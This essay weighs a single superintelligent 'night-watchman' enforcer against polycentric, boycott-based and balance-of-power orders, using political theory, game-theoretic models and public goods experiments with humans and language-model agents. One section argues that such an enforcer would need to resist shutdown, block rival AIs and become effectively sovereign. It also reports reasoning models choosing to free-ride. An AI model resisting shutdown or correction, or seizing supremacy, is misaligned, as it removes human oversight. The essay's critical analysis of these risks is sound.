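# Polycentric and Balance-of-Power Alternatives to a Single AI Enforcer

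## Exit rights, harm floors and the case for a single AI enforcer

Polycentric and balance-of-power alternatives to a single AI enforcer are proposals for keeping order in a world of very powerful AI without placing any one party above the rest. They respond to proposals that would give one artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, the narrow job of keeping the peace, stopping the gravest harms and, in some versions, making sure that people can leave a community they no longer want to live in. Supporters of the two approaches want much the same rules but disagree about who could enforce them.

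The two most important of those rules are exit rights and harm floors. An exit right is a person's effective ability to leave a community or jurisdiction. A harm floor is a minimum level of protection, for example against killing, torture and enslavement, that every community must provide, whatever its values. With both in place, a strict religious settlement and a libertine city could each run its own affairs without having to persuade the other.

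### What it takes to make exit real

The word "effective" makes that definition hard to satisfy. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an uncharted chain of islands where any like-minded group can found a community under its own charter. A minimal world government, UniGov, handles relations among the islands. The conservative Christian founders of one island have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian, and Alexander considers what she would need in order to leave.

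A person who wants to leave her community needs more than permission. She has to know that other places exist, so UniGov sends a teacher into every community to give every child a class about the others, with directions to the nearest UniGov representative. She has to get out safely, so UniGov provides a nearby embassy and a free ticket, and threatens to destroy any city that blocks her path or pressures her family. She also needs a place that will take her in. Communities on the islands may turn migrants away, so the capital, which UniGov governs itself, admits anyone who asks. Every community contributes to an army that backs these guarantees. Protecting a right to be left alone therefore requires public services and military force, and much of this work happens inside communities that may well resent it.

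The post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that the magician simply supplies a government that solves every problem as it comes up. The objection is fair, at least about where the difficulty lies, because the thought experiment assumes that enforcement already exists.

Harm floors protect people whom exit rights cannot help. A prisoner cannot walk to an embassy, a small child does not know to ask for one, and someone killed by a pathogen released on another continent was never part of the community that released it, so could not have left it. Alexander concedes that exit rights fail children and has UniGov impose strict child-rearing laws everywhere.

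Neither rule has any effect unless someone enforces it. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and a charter that bans torture changes little where the torturer runs the police. Somebody has to find out about the violation and then act against it, which takes resources and carries risk. An enforcer is any party, human or AI, that does both.

### Three test cases

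Violations differ a good deal, and an arrangement that copes with one may be useless against another.

Suppose a closed community will not let its members leave. Its leaders hold everyone's papers, filter what comes in from outside and punish the relatives of anyone who runs. Outsiders can detect this fairly easily, but the community threatens no neighbour and they lose nothing by ignoring it. The violation may go on for decades because it is hard to find anyone with a reason to take on the burden of intervening.

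A small group preparing a mass-casualty attack presents nearly the opposite problem. Everybody outside the group wants the attack stopped, but a dozen people in a rented laboratory give few signs of what they are doing until late in their preparations. An enforcer that deliberates for a month will act too late, and a single failure may kill millions.

A state, company or AI system that is already more powerful than any other may also try to become ruler by growing more powerful than all the others combined. The others can often see this coming, but opposing it is dangerous, and each would rather someone else went first. Any enforcer strong enough to stop the would-be ruler could also become ruler itself.

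### The classic argument for one enforcer

Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over trifles such as a smile or a slight. Distrust can lead even peaceable people to attack. Someone who suspects a neighbour of arming has a reason to strike first, and the neighbour, seeing this, then has a reason to do the same. A common power that both of them fear removes that reason.

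Hobbes also insisted that this power be single, and English politics supplied an example. In 1626 Parliament refused Charles I money for a war, so the king took it from his subjects as a forced loan. The dispute over who had the final say fed the tensions that later became civil war. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, Hobbes concluded that peace requires an impartial and absolute sovereign with final authority on all political issues. If two bodies share final authority, no one can judge a quarrel between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) calls Hobbes infamous for asking people to submit to a power without division or limit, but his reasoning about judges does not depend on favoring monarchy and applies equally to two courts or two AI systems.

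Max Weber's 1919 essay *Politics as a Vocation* defines a state as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may still use force, as when a householder fights off a burglar, but only with the state's permission. Weber meant this as a description of modern states. He noted that feudal law had permitted private warfare under certain conditions and that church courts had once had sole jurisdiction over some offences. The monopoly therefore developed over time, and some kind of order existed before it, though feudal warfare makes that order a poor model. No such monopoly exists between states even now.

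In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a minimal or "night-watchman" state that only enforces contracts and protects people against force, theft and fraud. He also argues that a market of competing protection agencies would end with one of them dominant. Nozick's state has far fewer duties than Hobbes's sovereign, but it keeps the monopoly on force because it needs that monopoly to carry them out.

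### The night-watchman ASI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's idea to geopolitics. The online essay is by a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The researcher developed the proposal during a week at the research organisation Forethought, which does not endorse it, and learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about something very similar in 2022.

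The essay assumes that the United States, China and perhaps others are racing to ASI, that the last stretch takes a year or two, and that engineers have more or less solved alignment. Even then, small groups can commit bioterrorism if many people have powerful AI, and if only a few have it, a state that is falling behind may prefer nuclear war to an enemy's decisive lead. In this scenario, the leading powers therefore build one ASI together. They agree on a document that sets out its duties, and they open the training process to each other so that all can check that the system follows the document and has no hidden back door.

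The watchman's central duties are to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterror. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Bargaining among the founders might weaken even the duty to prevent invasions. According to the essay, China might, regrettably, demand an exemption for Taiwan.

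Comparable ASIs are the greatest threat to such a system. The watchman would therefore stop training runs that might produce one, or audit the new system to make sure it won't do anything the watchman would want to prevent. According to the essay, this need not freeze AI progress, because the watchman keeps improving itself and can safely tolerate more capable systems as it does. It might trade in the world economy to earn the resources for these improvements.

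The watchman would also have duties that only loosely count as peacekeeping. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space prematurely, prevent AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming entrenched, and forbid extortion in negotiations between powers. A commenter called these additions poison pills, arguing that most bargaining uses some kind of leverage and few nations would give it up.

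The essay claims that the arrangement locks in almost nothing. The watchman keeps the peace while people who are wiser and better advised decide how to divide the universe. If countries later form a world government without coercion, it will not interfere. A consensus of the major powers can amend its duties or retire it. The essay also says the rule should not name the United States or China, since neither may matter in a century.

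There are two reasons to doubt this claim. First, a consensus rule gives every major power a veto over retiring the watchman, and a power that does well under the watchman has no reason to agree. Second, as a commenter observed, negotiations depend on what happens if they fail. Today the last resort is war. Without war, the watchman's designers would have to choose another. On Earth they might choose existing property rights, but space has hardly any, so the founders would have to settle at the start some of the questions that the essay proposes to postpone.

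### Peace between states is not protection for persons

The night-watchman essay leaves small crimes, including one-off murders, to ordinary states. This keeps the watchman's mandate narrow, but it also means the watchman does little for members of closed communities. A state that only refuses to let its people leave has not invaded anyone. Its conduct would fall within the watchman's duties if it amounted to genocide, or perhaps to entrenched AI-enforced authoritarianism, but many cases of captivity are neither. One commenter asked who may intervene when a state becomes brutally oppressive or when a persecuted region tries to secede, and the essay gives no general answer.

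To protect individuals, one would have to add UniGov's teachers, embassies and open capital to the watchman's job. This is a different kind of work, because satellites can detect troops on a border but not a threat made at home against a girl's parents. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog post that builds on Alexander's essay, treats the protection of exit as a narrow mandate. It is narrow in that it concerns a single right, but its reach is very wide. The same post warns that an international agency loses its credibility once activists use it to advance other causes, and many governments would see the policing of family life in their countries as such a use.

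### Why a narrow mandate seems to require supremacy

Even if the enforcer's mandate stays as narrow as the essay proposes, the need to find attackers would be enough to expand its powers. A few people with a laboratory can hide almost anywhere, so the enforcer must be able to search almost anywhere, including places that powerful governments keep secret, because a competent attacker would choose a place exempt from searches. The essay expresses hope for minimally intrusive surveillance and offers a guess that spotting bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard". One commenter suggested AI inspectors that search widely for a single class of weapon and then lose all memory of anything else, which no human inspector can do. Another replied that people have no reason to trust such a promise by default, and that whoever holds a power to search is tempted to use it for other things.

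A single AI enforcer must be able to stop an attempt to seize power as well as detect it, so it must remain able to defeat the strongest state or company in the world. A second ASI of equal ability could hide a weapons programme from it or beat it in a fight. An enforcer that tolerates independent equals therefore cannot guarantee the security the powers built it to provide, so it has a duty to block or audit them.

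The mandate's terms also need interpreting, such as whether it counts as an invasion if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Whoever decides such questions determines how far the mandate extends, and a violator allowed to decide them would permit its own conduct. The essay suggests a court-like panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance. It also suggests instructing the watchman to interpret the terms itself, either by simulating what a given panel would agree on or by working out a fair bargain among the world's powers in proportion to their strength.

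A state planning a war would first disable the enforcer if it could, so the enforcer must resist shutdown and any change to its aims, except through the procedure its founders fixed in advance.

Each of these steps is modest and each follows from the duty to prevent catastrophe. Put together, they describe a sovereign, which is a party that meets four conditions:

- it can override all others;
- it has the last word on what the rules mean;
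- it can stop rivals from forming;
- the others cannot remove it.

A short list of duties limits what such a party is supposed to do with its power. It does not make the power smaller.

An institution must meet all four conditions to be a sovereign, and many strong institutions fail at least one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, can press its rules on small countries, but *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* points out that more powerful nations can ignore it. A national supreme court has the last word on the constitution but commands no troops. The night watchman clearly meets the conditions about overriding others and stopping rivals. Whether it has the last word depends on who interprets its mandate, and it would not if it reliably obeyed an outside panel. The design is ambiguous about removal. On paper, a unanimous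 group of major powers can retire the watchman, but a single holdout keeps it in office, and even a unanimous decision would depend on the watchman recognising the consensus and complying, because nobody could force it to. The watchman is therefore at least very close to a sovereign.

The older term for such an outcome is "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine that acted only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" would qualify. So would a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and penalised everyone else. A world in which many independent parties all enforced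 the same exit rights might therefore count as a singleton, if their shared code directed enough of their conduct. But that world would have no ruler, and the dispute here is over whether there should be one.

Bostrom also argued that a singleton could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop, but that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today a state that ruins itself loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors, and may face intervention or a revolution inspired by a neighbour's example. None of these corrections would operate under a bad singleton. In particular, people could not exercise a right of exit, because the singleton's jurisdiction would cover everywhere they might go.

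### Variants with more than one watchman

The night-watchman essay describes several ways to divide the job. If the United States and China cannot trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese watchman overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. Neither would then be sovereign, but this raises the problem Hobbes saw in dividing power between king and Parliament. If the American watchman moves to stop an attack on Taiwan and the Chinese watchman moves to stop the American one, no higher authority can decide between them, and the essay leaves open how they would settle the dispute.

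Another variant applies the separation of powers. One system decides what keeping the peace requires, another verifies that the decision falls within the mandate, and a third carries it out. The systems might instead be divided by threat, with separate ones for biological weapons, unsafe AI and diplomacy. A commenter likened this to the "security services" in Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, which questions the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. Separating functions would make abuse harder, but the combined system may still override everyone else and suppress every rival. It would therefore remain a sovereign unless some branch answers to parties outside it.

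Other commenters objected to the monopoly itself. One wrote that a global entity with a monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, an existential risk in its own right, and preferred freedom and faster progress in defensive technology. The same commenter could accept several watchmen if each had its own territory and people could move freely between them. Another could not see how anything in charge of the world would keep a light touch in practice. A third proposed a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers drawn from the major powers, but doubted that it would last, because every member would be tempted to break away and seek dominance, and the council would have to watch its own founders constantly. These worries are untested, since nobody has built anything like a night watchman. They do imply that a plural order must show it can deal with the closed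 community, the attacker and the would-be ruler without any party coming to meet all four conditions.

Three alternatives to a single AI enforcer are a polycentric order, a balance of power and defensive technology. A polycentric order divides enforcement among several overlapping centres of decision that are formally independent and adjust to one another. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea for city services and shared natural resources. In a balance of power, the parties have the strength and the incentive to combine against any one of them that tries to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an AI version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter a bid for sole control by threatening to sabotage it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the proposal is worth taking seriously if its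 several assumptions hold. Defensive technology, such as vaccines, air filtration and verified software, makes protection easier relative to attack, leaving less for any enforcer to do. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

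## How many parties can punish a violator when none of them rules

A night watchman deters violations by threatening force that nobody can resist. Equals can also deter violations if enough of them, each acting independently, refuse to deal with a violator. Legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast call this collective punishment in *What Is Law?* (2012). (In the laws of war, the phrase means punishing a whole population for what a few of its members did.) Their examples of legal order apparently kept without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe.

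### What a boycott costs the cheat

Suppose a trader can cheat one of her partners for a one-time gain of 10. Each partner's business is worth 1 to her in every later period. Her discount factor is 0.9, meaning she values a gain one period away at 0.9 of the same gain today. If only the victim stops dealing with her, she loses 0.9 for the next period, 0.81 for the one after, and so on forever. These losses add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so she is still better off cheating. If five partners stop dealing with her, she loses 45, which outweighs the gain.

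In general, where n partners each refuse business worth v per period, the discount factor is δ and the gain from cheating is G, the boycott deters if

n × v × δ / (1 − δ) > G.

With the numbers above, two partners are enough to deter her, since she loses 18 if they boycott her. But the result depends heavily on patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.5 loses a total of only 1 for each partner who leaves, so deterring her would take eleven partners. Secrecy matters as much. If the partners discover only one cheat in five, she loses an average of 9 from a five-partner boycott, and cheating is profitable again.

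The boycott does not have to be permanent to deter a violator. If five partners take her back after two periods, she loses about 8.6, which is too little, but a third period raises the loss to about 12.2, which is enough. A temporary boycott is useful when the group may have punished the wrong person.

### Why anyone joins the boycott

Boycotting the cheat also costs her partners. Suppose each of them also earns 1 per period from trading with her. A partner who joins the boycott permanently gives up 9. But the other four would still cost her 36, enough to make her regret cheating, even if he kept trading with her. The boycott still deters cheating if three of the five keep trading with her, but if a fourth does too, the one remaining boycotter is not enough to deter her.

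Second-order free-riding means benefiting from the order that punishment maintains while leaving others to bear the burden of punishing violators. Second-order free-riders may never break the main rule themselves. One remedy is to boycott anyone who deals with a violator, but the same problem recurs because someone has to bear the burden of that boycott too.

The economic historian Avner Greif found a better remedy in the business letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could lie about the price and keep the difference. Greif argued that the merchants hired agents from within their own group, spread news about them by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

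On his account, each merchant had a selfish reason to respect the boycott. An agent whom everyone else refuses to hire has little left to lose, so it costs more to keep him honest. In the example, once four of the trader's five partners have dropped her, her one remaining relationship is worth 9, and cheating again would bring her 10. A partner who breaks the boycott should therefore expect to be cheated.

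Scholars dispute whether the Maghribis really worked this way. In 2012 the historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the evidence and argued that it shows no such coalition. In their reading, the traders took quarrels to court as other merchants did, and the few cases of ostracism that Greif cites do not show the whole group acting together. Greif defended his interpretation in a reply. The logic of his model holds either way, but the Maghribis are not a clear example of order without courts. Even if Greif is right, they were a small group who shared a religion and wrote to each other constantly, very unlike rival states with secret AI programmes.

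### Keeping track of strangers

A boycott also works only if people know who has cheated. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Weingast addressed this problem in 1990 with a model of the law merchant, the commercial customs that traders' own judges applied at medieval fairs. At the fairs of Champagne, merchants from distant towns might do business once and never meet again, so the victim of a fraud could not punish the cheat by withdrawing future trade.

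In their model, a private judge keeps records but commands no force:

1. Before a deal, a merchant may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. If so, the merchant refuses the deal.
2. If the other party then cheats, the victim may complain to the judge, but only if he made this check beforehand.
3. The judge hears the case and may award damages.
4. Nobody can make the cheat pay. If he doesn't, the judge records it, and later partners who check will refuse him.

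Allowing merchants to complain only if they have made the check prevents second-order free-riding. Checking costs money and mostly benefits other merchants by keeping everyone honest, so each merchant would prefer to leave it to the rest. But because a merchant who skips the check loses his right to complain, each has a private reason to pay for it.

This judge meets at most one of the four conditions that make a party sovereign, having the last word on what the rules mean. He cannot override the merchants by force, and they can remove him by taking their fees elsewhere. He could still abuse his position, for instance by demanding a bribe to keep an honest merchant's record clean. Milgrom, North and Weingast answer that his future fees depend on his reputation, so he has the same kind of reason to be honest as the merchants do.

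Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this history as well. They argue that the counts of Champagne ran courts at the fairs and had officials who enforced contracts. If so, a ruler backed the private arrangements, and the fairs are weaker evidence of what merchants could have done alone. The design is easier to defend than the history, because AI systems could keep a public record of who has broken an agreement with little effort, open to anyone about to deal with the violator.

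### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

Even perfect records do not help if the partners disagree about whether someone broke the rules. Suppose a seller delivers cloth a month late after a storm. One buyer thinks the seller broke the contract, while another calls it bad luck and keeps buying. If only a boycott by both would deter the seller, the first buyer's boycott achieves nothing, and a buyer who expects this will not start one.

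Hadfield and Weingast model this problem with buyers who each have a private view of which acts are wrongful, and no authority that can force anyone to do anything. They show that collective boycotts can still deter wrongs in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. This is possible because an institution announces a common classification of which acts are wrongful and which are not. A buyer who disagrees with some of its rulings may still follow it, because he would deter nobody by acting alone on his own view. The classification only has to protect enough of what he cares about to make joining the boycotts worthwhile.

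This gives a practical reason for several familiar features of law. The rules need to be public so that each buyer knows what the others will treat as a wrong. There should be one classification, because two competing ones would split the boycotters. General rules let people predict how the institution will rule on new cases. The institution also has to hear arguments from anyone, or people with unusual concerns would have no reason to think it will ever protect them.

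Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise the habit of equating law with a government strong enough to enforce it, which leaves unexplained how legal order arises without such a government. An account of their work on Econlib, an economics website, adds that even a government cannot sustain the rule of law without a good deal of private enforcement. Hobbes thought that agreements needed a ruler's force behind them. On this view, that force depends on people's cooperation, which in turn depends on a shared idea of what the force is for.

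Scott Alexander's UniGov both judges and punishes violations of exit rights and harm floors. Under this model, those two jobs could be separated. One body with no army could rule on whether a community has blocked a member's exit, while many independent parties decide whether to act on its rulings. The weakness is that the mechanism can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Boycotts can sustain a caste system as well as a ban on torture, and whoever captures the ruling body can turn everyone's punishment against the innocent. The parties' only protection is to ignore its rulings, and they would need some way to notice together that they should.

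### When the violator is the ruler

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) applies the same reasoning to governments. Its model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, and the ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. He can abuse either group, and each then decides whether to submit or to challenge him. A challenge removes him if both groups join it and fails if only one does.

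Suppose, with invented payoffs, that groups A and B each start with 8, an abuse by the ruler takes 6 from its victim, and a challenge takes 1 from each group that joins it. If the ruler abuses B, B keeps 2 by submitting but only 1 by challenging him alone. A joint challenge would restore B's loss and leave each group with 7, but A keeps 8 by doing nothing. In a single encounter, A therefore stays out, and B, expecting this, submits. The ruler can abuse one group as long as the other acquiesces.

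Repetition may change this, because A might accept a loss to help B today if it expects B's help when the ruler turns on A. But the ruler can counter by sharing the spoils. If he passes 2 of the 6 to A each time, A is better off than under a ruler who respects everyone's rights. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem whose asymmetries are hard to resolve without some central direction.

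The two groups may also disagree about what counts as abuse. If A regards freedom of worship as essential and B cares mostly about property, a ruler can confiscate B's land without A seeing any abuse. Limits on the ruler hold only if both groups recognize the same limits and react when he violates them against either group. A constitution or a negotiated pact can set those shared limits. It works when the ruler obeys them out of self-interest, because he would lose his position if he didn't. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

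The model describes much of the contest over a single AI enforcer if a leading AI company replaces the ruler and two blocs of states replace the citizens. The company needs energy, chips or legal protection from at least one bloc. It can offer that bloc privileged access in return for silence about what it does to the other.

### Do people pay to punish?

These models assume that people punish when it serves their interests. Economists have tested whether people also punish when it doesn't, mostly with the public goods game. In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes, but whatever the others do, a player earns the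 most by contributing nothing.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added punishment in an experiment published in 2002. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice, which meant a punisher could not gain from the target's later reform. Players still punished each other, and contributions rose over six rounds with the option but fell over six rounds without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues had already seen people pay to fine one another in experiments with shared resources.

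Selfish players would all have left the punishing to someone else, so the result is good evidence that this second-order free-riding is a tendency rather than a law. But the conditions favored punishers, who paid a third of what the target lost and had no reason to fear retaliation from an identified enemy.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four now stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. When they could punish, students in Boston gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while those in Athens gave 5.7. Punishment nearly tripled average contributions in Melbourne, from 4.9 tokens to 14.1, but in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat they were slightly lower with punishment than without. Punishment led to an improvement that was at least weakly significant in 11 of the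 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

The reason was that some players punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city, and contributions were lower where it was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge explains part of it. Players did not know who had punished them, but generous players were the most likely suspects, and people who had been punished in one round tended to punish generous players more in the next.

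Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. This counts against the hope that peer punishment can replace a state. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and formal law probably support each other, and they suggest that the damage done by revenge helps to explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state. The evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it cannot establish what causes what. Civic attitudes predicted antisocial punishment even after controlling for the rule of law, which fits Hadfield and Weingast's view that agreement about what counts as a wrong matters in its own right.

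Peer punishment can also leave a group worse off than no punishment. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that it did so over ten rounds but left groups better off over fifty, because players needed to punish less once everyone believed the threat. A group that expects to break up soon may therefore sensibly decide not to punish.

### Choosing to live under punishment

In those experiments the researchers decided whether punishment was available, but in a 2006 study Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide, which is closer to the question of whether independent parties would accept such a system voluntarily. In each of 30 rounds, 12 players each chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each token contributed to a group's project became 1.6 tokens, which the group's members shared equally. Everyone then received another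 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these on rewards, which gave the target one token for each one spent, or on punishments, which took three tokens from the target for each one spent.

Players increasingly moved to the sanctioning group, and by the last round 93 per cent of the 84 players were in it. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 out of 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the group without sanctions, and earned 51.4 compared with 41.9. When contributions are high, there is little to punish, so those who stay spend little on enforcement.

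Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). In five of the seven, the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up in the sanctioning group, and they earned barely more than the rest (42.6 against 41.3). In Warsaw, 83 per cent did, but their advantage in earnings was too uncertain to meet the criteria. The finding is more robust than most in the social sciences, but these data don't show whether it would hold where Herrmann and colleagues found the most antisocial punishment.

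The game leaves out harm between groups, which matters a great deal for enforcement between communities. A player who prefers to free-ride can stay in the group without sanctions, where the sanctioning group cannot punish him and he does not harm it. But the small group planning an attack and the would-be ruler both threaten people who have never agreed to live under a common institution with them.

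### The same choice for language models

If AI systems are to be enforcers, it matters whether they punish as people do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the Gürerk game with nearly the same rules. Seven agents played 15 rounds without communicating, under identities that changed every round. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Some of the models were ordinary language models, while OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series had been trained to reason at length before answering.

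| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
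| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The reasoning models contributed less, and some gave the textbook argument for it. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions reasoned that its best strategy was to free-ride because nothing there enforced cooperation. The non-reasoning models cooperated well but hardly ever punished. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas humans did the opposite.

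Rewards have an advantage in this game because a reward moves one token between players while a punishment destroys four, so a group that can manage with rewards alone will be richer. But the groups of Llama agents had no free riders, so we cannot infer from their success how they would have treated one. An order that protects exit rights has to deal with parties who do not want to cooperate, and it cannot keep rewarding them indefinitely for behaving. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence. They tested o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each. They also ran everything in early 2025 on models that newer systems have long since overtaken, so the gap between reasoning and ordinary models may not have lasted.

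Later work gives some support to the low rate of punishment, but also suggests that punishment can reduce cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared groups of language-model agents with human data on several classic experiments. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to those of humans. Punishment, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions collapsed furthest in the models that punished most.

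In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size. The agents did not take revenge either. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the amount it dealt out in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). If that held generally, AI enforcers might be less prone to the feuds that ruined cooperation in some of Herrmann's cities, but this would be of little use if punishment did not change behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case that matched the human pattern, in which agents punished low contributors early on and contributions then stayed higher without further punishment. The effect of punishment evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

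The most suggestive result comes from *Internal vs. External* (2026), in which agents wrote the rules of their own society. In 30 runs across three environments, agents who settled the rules by discussion never proposed that individuals should pay to punish one another. They proposed plenty of penalties, but left the simulation itself or an overseer to impose them. They assumed a central enforcer, much as Hobbes did, and may have picked up the habit from human writing, where penalties usually come from an authority. An automated process that evolved rules instead of debating them did arrive at peer punishment.

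These games are limited evidence of how AI enforcers would behave. An AI system that guards a state's borders or audits a rival's laboratory will act on instructions, and its operators can train it to punish reliably even if it would not do so unprompted. That training removes one source of second-order free-riding, but the operators can still free-ride themselves. A government that does not want to lose a trading partner can tell its AI to ignore a violation.

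### The three test cases

The closed community's violation is visible and ongoing. Its leaders gain something in every period that they hold people, so a boycott gives them a reason to let people leave only if they lose more from it per period than they gain from captivity. If holding members is worth 3 to them per period and each outside partner is worth 1, a boycott by five partners is enough, but a boycott by two is not. A community that grows its own food and wants nothing from outside loses nothing, however many partners join the boycott. AI may make this kind of self-sufficiency easier.

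Second-order free-riding is also at its worst here. A Maghribi merchant had reason to avoid a known cheat because he might be the next victim. Someone who buys timber from the closed community for cash runs no such risk, so only principle or anger would make him stop, and these have often not been enough to make governments act against far worse atrocities. A general embargo would also hurt the people it is supposed to free. Refusing to handle the leaders' money or let them travel would target the leaders more directly, but it would not get a frightened member past the guards. At best, the mechanism pressures leaders who have something to lose outside the community into letting people go.

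The threat of a boycott does almost nothing directly to stop a small group preparing a mass-casualty attack. The group hides its work, needs to succeed only once, and its members may not care about their future dealings with anyone. In the formula, their discount factor is close to zero, so adding partners to the boycott hardly changes the result. But the threat can influence their suppliers. A company that makes DNA to order gains very little from one careless sale and depends on thousands of later ones, so it has a strong reason to screen its customers if other firms, insurers and governments would all stop dealing with it for failing to. Someone must detect careless sales, perhaps by placing test orders, before an attacker uses one.

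A would-be ruler is easier to see, and it normally starts out dependent on others for money, materials and skilled people. But the prize is far larger than the gain from an ordinary fraud. If ruling were worth 1,000 on the scale used above, it would take 112 partners to outweigh it. The losses also stop if the bid succeeds, since a ruler can compel people to trade with it. The others therefore have to act before then, while each step still looks small and the would-be ruler can buy some of them off, as in Weingast's model. Agreeing on a line in advance, such as a limit on secret training runs, would help them react together. If the strongest party can already make everything it used to buy, a boycott will not stop it, and the others will need enough power to resist it.

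## What Ostrom found about self-governing communities, and what carries over to AI

Communities that have enforced their own rules for centuries rarely begin with a penalty as drastic as cutting off a violator. They rely on small fines, neighbours who watch each other and a quick hearing when somebody objects. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying why some self-governing communities last and others fail. Her work is probably the best evidence that people can enforce rules on one another without a ruler. But most of that evidence comes from canals, fisheries and forests, where a violation usually means somebody loses some water or fish.

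### From city police to shared water

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren responded to reformers who thought that only a single large government could bring order to the many overlapping cities, counties and special districts in American metropolitan areas. They called such areas "polycentric", but did not assume that the many centres of decision would work well together. They thought an area functions as a system only to the extent that its governments take account of each other. Governments can do this, for example, by competing, making contracts or taking their conflicts to some central mechanism, so the original definition leaves room for a common court.

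In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea by comparing large and small police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better across their measures. Size did help with some support work, since metropolitan areas were more efficient when many forces patrolled but only a few providers ran radio communications and crime laboratories. AI enforcers could copy this division, with many parties acting against violations and a few shared laboratories tracing pathogens to their source.

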